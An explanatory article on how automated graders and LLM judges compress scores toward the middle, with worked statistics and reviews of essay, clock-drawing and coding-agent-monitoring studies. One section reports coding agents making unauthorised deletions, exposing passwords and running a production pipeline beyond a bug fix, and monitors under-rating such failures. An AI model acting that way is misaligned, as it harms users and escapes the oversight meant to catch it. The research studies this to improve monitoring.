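# Score compression in automated graders and the under-penalizing of severe failures

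## What does it mean for a grader to compress the tails?

An automated grader is a model that assigns a score or a pass/fail verdict to an output. The output is usually another AI model's work, such as an answer, a summary, a program, or the record of a task that a software agent carried out. A common kind of grader is the LLM judge, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that rates the output using instructions or a scoring guide, called a rubric. Score compression means that a grader's scores for bad and good outputs are closer together than the scores people give the same outputs, so very poor work scores too high and excellent work too low. The tails are the rare outputs at the two ends of the quality scale. Researchers have measured compression in real graders, but people use the word loosely for several different faults, and the usual statistics don't distinguish between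 them.

### Where graders work and what they return

Organisations use automated graders mostly because expert human graders are slow and expensive, which the research organisation RAND names as the constraint on evaluating language models at scale. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, also cites consistency, since the same automatic test can run on many models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company's engineers, describes code-based, model-based and human graders. Code can check that a refund reached the database, but judging whether a support agent showed empathy for a frustrated customer requires an LLM or a person.

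In a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, graders score every answer and the developer reports an average or a pass rate. Graders also monitor systems already in use. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small judge that gates each step of a running system. In training, the grader's score becomes the reward that shapes the next version of a model. Developers often use a reward model for this. *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains that a reward model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers to return a number, usually without an explanation. Other developers use judges to filter training data, keeping only the highest-scoring examples.

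A grader can output a number on a scale (often 1–5 or 0–100), a pass/fail verdict, or a comparison that picks the better of two outputs. A comparison gives only an order, so even if both answers are dangerous, one of them still wins. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Format is the Filter* that when each candidate competes only within a small group, the winner of a weak group can score as high as the winner of a strong one. Comparisons also take more work. According to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the work of scoring outputs singly grows in proportion to their number, while the work of comparing them in pairs grows with its square. Judging whether an output is acceptable, rather than just better than another, requires a number or a verdict. Strictly, compression applies only to numerical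 scores. A pass/fail grader has only two levels, and its errors are missed failures and false alarms.

### Four faults in one small example

Suppose people give five outputs the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. These human scores are the standard for checking a grader. The example ignores the error that real human scores contain.

Grader A gives the five outputs 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Each score is one point above the human score, except where the human score is already the maximum. This is leniency, which means that scores are too favourable on average, whatever their spread. The opposite fault is harshness, or severity. A's mean absolute error, the average absolute distance between its scores and the human scores, is 0.8 points.

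Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed studies of people rating other people at work and found that the most common test for leniency was whether the average rating exceeded the midpoint of the scale. That test assumes that the average worker belongs at the midpoint, but they pointed out that employers try to raise the average through selection and training. A good AI model may likewise deserve mostly 4s, so only a comparison with human scores can show that a grader is lenient.

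Grader B gives 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. It compresses the tails by scoring the worst output a point too high and the best a point too low. These two errors cancel in the average, which is exactly right at 3, and B's mean absolute error is only 0.4, the lowest of the three graders.

Grader C gives every output a 4, for a mean absolute error of 1.4. This is clumping, which means giving most outputs the same score, wherever that score lies on the scale. C is also lenient, but a grader that gave every output a 3 would clump just as badly even though its average would be correct. Saal and colleagues called for a similar distinction in human ratings, using "central tendency" for ratings that gather at the midpoint and "restriction of range" for ratings that gather anywhere. One simple measure of clumping, which Gondara and colleagues use, is the chance that two outputs drawn at random receive the same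 score. The inverse of that chance is the number of equally used levels that would produce as many ties. By this measure, the human scores in the example use five levels, B's scores use the equivalent of 2.8, and C's use one.

The remaining fault is failing to notice an error at all. A grader D might match the human scores on four of the outputs but overlook the fatal mistake in the worst one and give it a 5. Its scores would be 5, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A gave the same five scores in a different order, so D has the same average (3.8) and spread. Its mean absolute error (0.8) is also the same. Subtracting one point from every score would bring A very close to the human scores, but the same correction would leave the worst output with a 4 from D and make D's four correct scores wrong.

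### Measuring the squeeze

Two numbers measure compression. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the grader's scores (how far they typically lie from their average) divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. The standard deviation is 1.41 for the human scores and 0.89 for B's, so B's spread ratio is 0.63. The score slope is how many points the grader's score rises, on average, for each additional point of human score, based on the best-fitting straight line. A slope of 1 means no compression. B's slope is 0.6, so when people rate one output two points higher than another, B rates it 1.2 points higher on average.

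The two are related by a simple identity:

score slope = correlation × spread ratio

Here the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. For B it is 0.95, and 0.95 × 0.63 gives the slope of 0.6. A low slope can therefore come from a narrow range or from erratic scoring. A grader that gave the five outputs 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 would use the whole scale and have a spread ratio of 1, but its slope would be only 0.3. It would still rate the worst output too high on average, because its scoring is erratic. Reporting both the slope and the spread ratio distinguishes this grader from B.

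Leniency can also lower these figures. A's spread ratio is 0.82 and its slope is 0.8 only because the scale stops at 5, so A could not score the best output any higher. On a longer scale, both would be 1.

### Why the usual agreement measures miss it

Most studies check a grader with some measure of agreement, and mean absolute error is the plainest. Agreement within one point, also called adjacent agreement, is the share of outputs on which grader and human scores differ by no more than one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard measure in essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and corrects for chance:

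QWK = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

"By chance" means that the grader's scores stay the same but are assigned to the outputs at random. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For B, the observed average squared gap is 0.4 and the chance value is 2.8, so the QWK is 1 − 0.4/2.8, or about 0.86.

| Grader | Scores | Average | Mean absolute error | Within one point | QWK | Spread ratio | Score slope |
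|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| B (compressed) | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| C (clumped) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| D (misses one error) | 5, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

B is the best grader in the table, or ties for best, on all three agreement measures. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, cite a QWK of 0.70 as the accepted minimum for an automated essay scorer and a conventional scale that calls anything above 0.81 "almost perfect". B meets both thresholds, while A, at 0.80, meets only the first, and for a quite different reason. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, note that a grader that shifts every score up and one that pulls every score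 toward the middle can reach similar QWK, but subtracting a constant corrects only the first.

Correlation also misses some scoring errors. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) note in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems* that it stays high even if every score is too high by the same amount. It also doesn't change when scores are compressed evenly toward the middle.

Five outputs spread evenly over the scale are an unusually hard test for B, because in practice most outputs score near the middle. Suppose people score 100 outputs and give two 1s, eighteen 2s, sixty 3s, eighteen 4s and two 5s, and B treats each level as before. Its mean absolute error is then 0.04, its agreement within one point is 100%, its exact agreement is 96%, and its QWK is 0.96. B still gives neither of the two worst outputs a 1. Even if it gave both a 3, agreement within one point would only fall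 to 98% and QWK to 0.89.

The spread ratio and the slope have the same problem, because they are also averages and the middle of the scale dominates them. On these 100 outputs, B's spread ratio rises to 0.88 and its slope to 0.85, although B behaves the same at each level as in the small example. QWK also depends on which outputs are in the sample. Doewes and colleagues give an example in which one rater scores two items 1 and 2, the other scores them 2 and 1, and both give a third item the same score. QWK is 0.50 if that score is 3 and almost 0.8 if it is 4, even though the raters' disagreement is the same.

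The remedy is to check each level separately, looking at what scores the grader gave to all the outputs that people scored 1, then to those they scored 2, and so on. Doewes and colleagues recommend inspecting the full grid of human against automated scores for a related reason. Checking each level requires more human scores than calculating a single coefficient, because the end levels have the fewest examples. Two 1s in a hundred outputs are enough to show that B has a problem, but far too few to estimate how large it is.

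### Why the bottom of the scale matters more

A grader that compresses the tails scores the worst work too high and the best work too low, but the two errors rarely do equal harm. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* about a screening test in which patients draw a clock face and a low score suggests cognitive impairment. Rating a badly impaired drawing too high can leave a case undetected, while rating an intact drawing 4 instead of 5 mainly adds false alarms and review work.

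The same asymmetry appears wherever a low score is supposed to trigger an action, such as blocking an answer, halting an agent or calling a person to look. A 5 scored as a 4 still passes, but a 1 scored as a 2 may also pass, depending on the operator's threshold. Ranking the answers correctly does not prevent this. Sunkavalli (2026) makes this point about essay graders in *LLM Judges as Raters*. When scores have absolute consequences, such as a pass mark, the outcome depends on how a rater maps quality onto the scale, and two raters can differ widely in that while correlating equally well with human scores.

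Three more terms describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of true failures that the grader flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures. Suppose that only the two outputs people scored 1, out of the same 100, count as failures. If the operator flags every output that B scores 1, recall is zero. If the operator raises the threshold to 2, B catches both failures but also flags the eighteen outputs that people scored 2, so the false-alarm rate is 18% and precision is 10%. A monitoring team may accept that many false alarms, but it can only make that choice if it knows that B compresses scores.

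Different errors matter in other uses. If a developer keeps only the highest-scoring examples for training, errors at the top of the scale determine which examples are kept. In a benchmark average, errors at the two ends can offset each other, as they do for B. A model trained on B's scores would earn the same reward for a response that deserves a 1 as for one that deserves a 2, so training would not favor the better response.

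A severe failure is an output that would cause serious harm, which is different from an output that deserves a low score. A garbled reply may deserve a 1 and hurt nobody, while a fluent medical answer with a tenfold dosing error may get a 4 from any grader that does not check the dose. When a grader lets severe failures through, compression is therefore only one possible cause. It could equally be leniency, clumping or an oversight like D's, and the remedy depends on which it is. A constant correction deals with leniency. The usual tool for compression is post-hoc calibration, in which an analyst uses an anchor set (a small set of outputs with human scores) to fit a mapping from grader scores to human scores, without changing the grader. Neither helps much with D, because it gives the worst output the same 5 it gives the best.

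## How well established is it that graders pull scores toward the middle?

Researchers have found compression in most of the settings they have checked, but its size varies widely and some tests show none. The best evidence comes from the clock-drawing test for cognitive impairment and from student essays, which are available in large public collections with human scores. Evidence from other fields is thinner. Studies there often report only average errors or correlations, which can't separate compression from other faults.

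### One thousand essays

Rangel and Davalos ran the broadest of these tests. They drew 1,000 essays at random from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays by US students in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. They gave 18 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the official rubric and one fixed zero-shot prompt, meaning a prompt with no example essays. The models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of their scores, compared with 85% for the human raters. The median model's spread ratio was 0.62.

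The compression is clearer when the results are broken down by human score. The models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that people scored 1 and 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, so their average rose by only 1.85 points while the human score rose by five. The median model gave a 1 to only 8% of the 79 essays that people scored 1, and it matched the human score on only 3% of the 72 essays that people scored 5 or 6. The 4.00 average is based on only ten essays.

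The slope was this low because the models used a narrow range of scores and also scored erratically. The median model's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.53. Multiplying that by the spread ratio of 0.62 gives a slope of roughly 0.33, close to the 0.37 that the averages at the two ends imply. With the same correlation, the slope would have been only about 0.53 even if the models had spread their scores as widely as people did.

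Essay length explains some of the disagreement. Human scores followed length closely (a rank correlation of 0.73), and the median model's scores much less so (0.42). The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Short essays mostly had low human scores and long essays had high ones, so a grader that gives less weight to length will look compressed even if it doesn't otherwise avoid the ends of the scale. Rangel and Davalos point out that the models may be closer to the rubric than the human raters are in how they treat length. They still see a problem of scale, because post-hoc calibration that included length closed most of the gap.

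All 18 models compressed scores, but some scored higher than humans on average and others lower. Their average scores ranged from 0.49 points below the human average (gpt-oss-20b) to 0.28 above it (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), and 12 of the 18 were below it. Kimi-K2.6 compressed scores like the others even though its average was within 0.01 points of the human average, so checking only its average would not have revealed the problem.

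The evidence on proprietary models is much weaker. Rangel and Davalos also tested four Claude models, but only on the first 50 essays. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, reached a QWK of 0.748 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.85), about the same as the 0.745 that other researchers had reported for agreement between human raters on this collection. At the rates in the full sample, 50 essays would include about four 1s and about four 5s or 6s, too few to show how a grader treats either end of the scale. A good QWK doesn't rule out compression either, since grader B reached 0.86 even though its scores were compressed.

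### Narrow, but around different numbers

Earlier essay studies also found narrow spreads, often with a large shift in the average. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 score 1,783 essays from the original ASAP collection on a scale of 1 to 6. GPT-3.5 scored much more harshly than the human raters, averaging 1.90 against about 4.26, and its scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.56 against 0.84.

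A harsh grader with a narrow spread of scores lowers the scores of strong essays much more than it raises those of weak ones. GPT-3.5's correlation with a human rater was 0.23, so the slope of its scores against the human scores was about 0.15. A straight line with that slope would give about 1.4 to an essay that people scored 1, and about 2.2 to an essay that people scored 6. The weakest essays would gain less than half a point, and the strongest would lose almost four.

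Model scores varied less than human scores in a small test by Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*. Five models scored 67 project essays from an Italian psychology course out of 30. Human totals ranged from 19 to 30, with a standard deviation of 2.17. The models' totals, averaged over three runs, had standard deviations between 0.57 and 0.80. Claude 3.5 gave every essay at least 28, including the one that people scored 19, so its scores clustered near the top of the scale rather than the middle.

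The prompt also affects how widely the scores spread. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on three essay collections, once with the full rubric and once with little more than the scale and the names of the traits to score. With both prompts, the model's scores spread less widely than the human scores on all ten reported measures. The full rubric raised the spread ratio from 0.71 to 0.90 on ASAP 2.0, but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.54 for grammar in essays by English learners. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that scores from another model, Gemma 3 12B, also stayed near the average on practice essays for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, while human raters used the full range.

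These graders all worked from instructions alone. Gayed (July 2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested one that had learned from human scores. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B (trained it further) on 480 scored essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model then scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays on topics it had not seen. The public data give human scores only as low, medium or high, so Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands.

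The model put 42.3% of the low-band essays and 27.0% of the high-band essays in the middle band. Only two of the 12,100 essays were off by two bands, both rated low by humans and high by the model. Both texts break off mid-sentence in the public files, so the human raters may have had a reason for the low mark that was not available to the model. The model moved 51.1% of low-band essays by writers with European first languages up to the middle band, compared with 34.0% of those by writers with East Asian first languages.

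Gayed describes this as a tendency to compress, but the counts show that the range was hardly narrower than the human one. With the bands numbered 1 to 3, the spread ratio is 0.93, the correlation is 0.70 and the score slope is 0.66, so most of the shortfall in the slope comes from disagreement about which essays belong at the ends. Bands also exaggerate small differences, because scoring 2.5 instead of 2.0 moves an essay from low to medium.

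The table compares these results. The spread ratios in every row but the last are calculated from the standard deviations or counts that each study published.

| Study | Grader and material | Average minus human average | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and Barbosa | GPT-3.5, scale 1–6 | −2.36 | 0.67 |
| Kundu and Barbosa | Llama 2, same essays | −0.64 | 0.79 |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | Claude 3.5, total out of 30 | +2.80 | 0.26 |
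| Gaggioli and colleagues | Mistral 24B, same essays | −0.71 | 0.37 |
| Kucia and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, ASAP 2.0, scale only | −0.39 | 0.71 |
| Kucia and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, ASAP 2.0, full rubric | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Gayed | Fine-tuned Gemma 3, three bands | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| Rangel and Davalos | 18 open-weight models, ASAP 2.0 | −0.49 to +0.28 | 0.62 (median) |

The spread ratio is below 1 in every row, whether the grader was harsh, lenient or right on average. The one exception in these essay studies is doubtful. On a second, narrative task, Kundu and Barbosa report a standard deviation of 2.68 for Llama 2 and 2.42 for a human rater. But Llama 2 sometimes gave scores outside the scale on that task, which inflated its spread. It gave one essay a total of 26 when the maximum was 15.

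### Clock drawings

A random sample of essays contains few very bad or very good ones. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in May 2026 by choosing 597 clock drawings, about 100 at each level of the scale. People aged 65 and over had tried to draw a clock showing 11:10 as part of a long-running US survey. Human scores ran from 0, for a drawing not recognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. Four LLM judges (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) scored the same images from a written rubric. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained several image models on human-scored drawings from the same survey.

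GPT-5 did well on the usual measures but badly at the ends of the scale. Its mean absolute error was 0.67 points, and 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score. The best image model, a vision transformer (a neural network that processes a picture as a set of patches), had a lower error of 0.52 points, with 91% of its scores within one point. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people scored 5. It was exactly right on 35% of the zeros and 22% of the fives. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at the top, giving a 5 to only three of the 100.

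Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a scoring habit and not a failure to see the differences. They note that GPT-5 did give 5s, including to 26 of the drawings that people scored 4. Their argument is stronger at the bottom of the scale than at the top. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 drawings that people scored 0 and to only two that people scored 1, so it could tell those levels apart and was strict about what counted as a 0. At the top, it gave a 5 to more of the drawings that people scored 4 (26) than of those that people scored 5 (22). A grader that could tell those levels apart and was only cautious would still have given more 5s to the better drawings.

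The trained image model also pulled scores toward the middle, and GPT-5 did so only modestly more, though the difference is statistically detectable. GPT-5's score slope was lower by 0.049 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096), and it erred toward the centre on 34.0% of the drawings, compared with 25.6% for the image model. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 or a 5 has to be toward the centre. However, GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four LLM judges, and Zhang and colleagues found more severe compression in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

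Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt, and both had large effects on GPT-5's accuracy at the top of the scale but almost none at the bottom. Adding 30 scored example drawings, five for each level, reduced its mean absolute error from 0.67 to 0.56. Accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on the fives, but only from 35% to 41% on the zeros. They also removed the medical wording, in case it kept the model from giving scores that might imply a diagnosis. That raised the mean absolute error to 0.82 and cut accuracy on the fives to 5%, while accuracy on the zeros was 37%.

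Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5 score 386 paper drawings from a clinical group in Thailand, and it again pulled low scores up and high scores down. This makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one survey, and shows that the pattern carries over to other patients. But the Thai study used the same six-level scale, so it doesn't show whether the pattern extends to other kinds of grading.

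For screening, Zhang and colleagues counted any score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. Sensitivity is the medical name for recall, and specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

| Grader | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
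| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |
| Vision transformer, ordered levels | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| Vision transformer, continuous score | 0.65 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

In these figures, compression doesn't hide the worst cases, at least with this cutoff. A drawing that deserves a 0 and gets a 1 is still far below the line, so this error, the most visible in the study, did no harm to screening. The harmful errors were on good drawings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72% of the intact drawings 3 or lower, so a clinic that relied on it would face many false alarms. But if the clinic acted only on scores of 0, GPT-5 would miss about 63 of the 97 worst drawings.

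### Outside schools and clinics

In July 2026 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested 16 models as monitors of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software (*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, 2026). Researchers inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions. The models then rated 2,904 sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). If graders of AI behaviour also compress scores toward the middle, they would rate the worst failures too low on this scale.

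Some of the 16 models pulled scores toward the middle. Apollo Research reports that models can score mild failures too high and severe ones too low, and that Gemini 3.5 Flash consistently underrated moderate and severe violations. Other models generally leaned in one direction, with Gemini 2.5 Flash tending toward high severity and the Claude models toward low. The models also disagreed a great deal about individual cases. In one session, an agent assigned to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and made changes that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8, and the graders that Apollo Research quotes gave it anything from 2 to 7. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2, but the graders' scores ran from 1 to 8, and compression alone would not produce an 8 for a trivial failure.

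The strongest graders did well overall, and Claude Opus 4.8's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. But the reference scores came from a pipeline of other models, which the researchers refined until it matched their judgement in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. If that pipeline also compressed severity, the test could not detect the shared compression. Only 45 of the sessions had a reference score of 10, so the evidence is weakest for catastrophic failures.

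Other work outside education and medicine measures leniency rather than compression. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five LLM judges scored assessments of how risky it was to do business with particular merchants. Their scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts, but this average doesn't show whether the judges also pulled scores toward the middle.

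*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares many combinations of model and prompt for rating sentiment and toxicity in text. On a scale of 1 to 7, 97% of the combinations had a mean absolute error above half a point for toxicity, but only 20% had an average bias of more than 0.2 points. For sentiment, just 3% exceeded either threshold. The toxicity ratings therefore contained large errors that mostly cancelled out. Both compression and random scatter produce this result, and breaking the scores down by toxicity level would distinguish them.

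### Tests that find no compression

The most important counterexample comes from Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders, whose main analyses were planned before data collection. The audit began with 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1000. On average, 12 LLM judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. These gaps may overstate how severely the judges compress scores, because human scores contain error, and sorting essays by an error-prone score creates this kind of pattern even if the grader doesn't compress scores. Sunkavalli therefore treats both numbers as upper bounds.

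For a fairer check, he used the original ASAP collection, which has two independent human scores for each essay. He grouped the essays by one rater's score and compared the 11 available LLM judges' scores with the other rater's. Because the two raters' errors are independent, an essay that the first rater scored too low by chance is no more likely to be scored too low by the second. As a control, he put the human raters through the same procedure.

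Whether the judges compressed scores depended on the writing task, even with the same models and the same kind of prompt. On two of the four tasks, all 11 judges compressed scores and the control showed the opposite pattern, so the compression was not an artefact of the method. A third task showed no compression. On the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the pattern reversed, and the typical judge was relatively generous to the stronger essays. Agreement on that task was also unusually good, with the best judge's correlation with one human rater at 0.69, compared with 0.62 between the two humans. This analysis was not part of the original plan, but it is a more demanding test than a comparison with a single human score. The two tasks on which compression held up are the two that Kundu and Barbosa had chosen in 2024.

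An LLM judge of AI behaviour has also agreed well with humans at the extremes of the scale. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic tool that generates conversations with a model and has an LLM judge rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the model shows some unwanted behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. To check the judge, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, the highest of 11 models. When they sorted scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most often in the low and high groups. They found no systematic error in the few cases where one side gave a low score and the other a high one.

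This is evidence against the idea that LLM judges always avoid the ends of the scale, but it is limited. Forty transcripts is a small number to divide among three groups. The developers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and one other Claude model, so the result shows what a tuned grader can do. The groups are also wide enough that a judge could compress its scores and still agree perfectly at both ends. For example, it could give a 3 to every transcript deserving a 1 and a 7 to every transcript deserving a 10, a spread of four points instead of nine. Such compression hardly matters for the tool's main purpose, because Gupta and colleagues usually count a behaviour as present at 7 or above, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to tell a 7 from a 10.

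### How far the pattern generalises

An LLM judge that scores essays from a rubric, without examples or tuning, will probably compress the scores somewhat. The amount can't be predicted because it varies with the model, the prompt and the writing task. Compression also appears when graders score clock drawings, so it isn't limited to text or education. The evidence is mixed for monitoring AI agents, where severe failures matter most, and the largest test used other models as its standard.

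Newer models may still compress scores. GPT-5.4 made larger errors on the clock drawings than GPT-5 did, and in the 1,000-essay study compression appeared in every model family and at every size. The good results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 are encouraging about agreement in general, but 50 essays provide little evidence about scoring at the ends of the scale.

The largest uncertainty concerns the human scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which five LLM judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. For overall quality, the correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 correlation between two people. If one of those people replaced the automated grader and used the same range of scores as a colleague, the score slope would still be only 0.47, and by that measure the person would look badly compressed too.

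## How much of the apparent compression is a statistical artefact?

Some of the apparent compression is a statistical artefact, because human scores contain errors, and sorting outputs by an error-prone score makes any grader look compressed, even a perfect one. In the 1,000-essay study by Rangel and Davalos, rater error can explain roughly two-fifths of the shortfall at each end of the scale. The models account for the rest, but at least half of their share comes from confusing strong essays with middling ones, and the remainder from using too narrow a range of scores.

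### Two sources of a low slope

The identity that links the score slope to the spread ratio follows from two definitions. Both use the covariance, which is the average product of the two scores' distances from their own averages. Dividing the covariance by the square of the human standard deviation (SD) gives the slope. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Combining the two:

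score slope = covariance / (human SD)² = correlation × (grader SD / human SD) = correlation × spread ratio

The median model in the essay study had both a narrow range and erratic scores, and its slope was 0.53 × 0.62, or about 0.33.

The models' average scores at the two ends of the scale provide a check on this figure. The human scores average 2.94, so an essay that people scored 6 is 3.06 points above average. A grader with a slope of 0.33 and the same average as the raters should give that essay 2.94 + 0.33 × 3.06, or 3.95, and should give an essay that people scored 1 a 2.30. The models averaged 4.00 and 2.15. The match is close given how rough the inputs are. The 0.53 is a rank correlation used in place of the ordinary one, and both it and the spread ratio are medians over 18 models, so they may come from different models.

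QWK gives a second check. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that simplifies, when grader and raters have the same average, to:

QWK ≈ correlation × 2s / (1 + s²), where s is the spread ratio

The formula gives 0.475 for the median model, and the published median is 0.481. It also explains why compression affects QWK so little. A spread ratio of 0.62 lowers the slope by 38% but lowers QWK by only about 10%.

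Erratic scoring can produce a low slope almost by itself. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric for essays from the same collection, its spread ratio was 0.90 and its QWK was 0.60. Solving the formula for the correlation gives about 0.60, which makes the slope about 0.54. Widening the model's scores to the full human spread would raise that slope only to 0.60.

A grader can also rank outputs much as a person does and still exaggerate the differences between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares an LLM judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs. Each pair contained a decompiler's raw output (source code reconstructed from machine code) and an LLM's tidied version of it. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human's, but its gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large. Almost all the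 disagreement was about the raw code. On clarity of naming, the human gave the raw code an average of 2.05 and the judge 1.10, while both gave the tidied code about 4.6. With only one human rater, there is no way to tell whether the judge was too harsh on raw code or the human too generous.

### Why a perfect grader would look compressed

Even a grader that gave every essay the score it deserved can appear to underrate excellent work when raters make occasional mistakes. Very few essays deserve a 6, so overrated 5s can make up a large share of the essays rated 6. Suppose 60 essays deserve a 5 and raters give one in ten of them a point too many. If raters give ten essays a 6 in total, six of those deserve a 5, and the perfect grader's average for the ten is 5.4. The same thing happens in reverse at the bottom of the scale. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases picked for an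 extreme measurement are usually less extreme than the measurement suggests.

Uto's analysis uses the standard model of this problem, in which each human score is a true score plus a random rater error. The true score is the average that the whole population of raters would give. Reliability is the share of the variance in human scores (the square of their standard deviation) that comes from true scores. If true scores and errors both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, then:

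expected true score = average + reliability × (human score − average)

Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, report a QWK of 0.745 between human raters on this essay collection. Under Uto's assumptions, that is a slightly cautious estimate of the reliability of a single rating. At that reliability, a perfect grader would average 2.94 + 0.745 × 3.06, or about 5.2, on essays that people scored 6, and about 1.5 on those they scored 1.

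The models' scores were 2.0 points too low at the top, and rater error explains about 0.8 of that. They were 1.15 points too high at the bottom, and rater error explains about 0.5 of that. Because of rater error, even a perfect grader's slope would be 0.745 rather than 1. Dividing the models' slope of 0.33 by 0.745 gives an estimate that their scores rise 0.44 points for each point of true score, which is still severe compression.

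The spread ratio needs a similar allowance because rater error widens the human scores. A perfect grader would have a spread ratio of √0.745, or 0.86. Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubric (0.90) therefore did not use too narrow a range, but the median model in the 1,000-essay study (0.62) clearly did.

### How far to trust the estimate

The true reliability for these essays could be higher or lower than 0.745. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) reports that experts scored PERSUADE 2.0, a closely related collection of student essays, double-blind, with a third rater settling disagreements where necessary. The published reliability describes the ratings before disagreements were settled, so the final scores should be more reliable. If they are as good as an average of two ratings, their reliability is about 0.85.

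However, *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) traces the 0.745 reliability to the original PERSUADE corpus, whose published scores have a standard deviation of 1.16, compared with 1.06 for the 1,000 essays. The same amount of rater error makes up a larger share of the variance when scores vary less, so the reliability for the 1,000 essays would be about 0.69.

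| Assumed reliability | Perfect grader's average on 6s | Perfect grader's average on 1s | Share of top gap due to rater error | Share of bottom gap due to rater error | Models' slope after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (less varied essays) | 5.05 | 1.60 | 47% | 52% | 0.48 |
| 0.745 (published figure) | 5.22 | 1.49 | 39% | 43% | 0.44 |
| 0.85 (like two raters averaged) | 5.54 | 1.29 | 23% | 25% | 0.39 |

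Rater error therefore explains somewhere between a quarter and a half of the gaps, and the corrected slope stays below 0.5 in every row.

These figures assume that rater errors average zero, are equally large at every level, and are unrelated to the grader's errors. The assumption that they average zero is weakest at the ends of the scale, because a rater can't score an excellent essay above 6. The average for essays that people scored 6 is also based on only ten essays, so chance alone could move it by a few tenths of a point.

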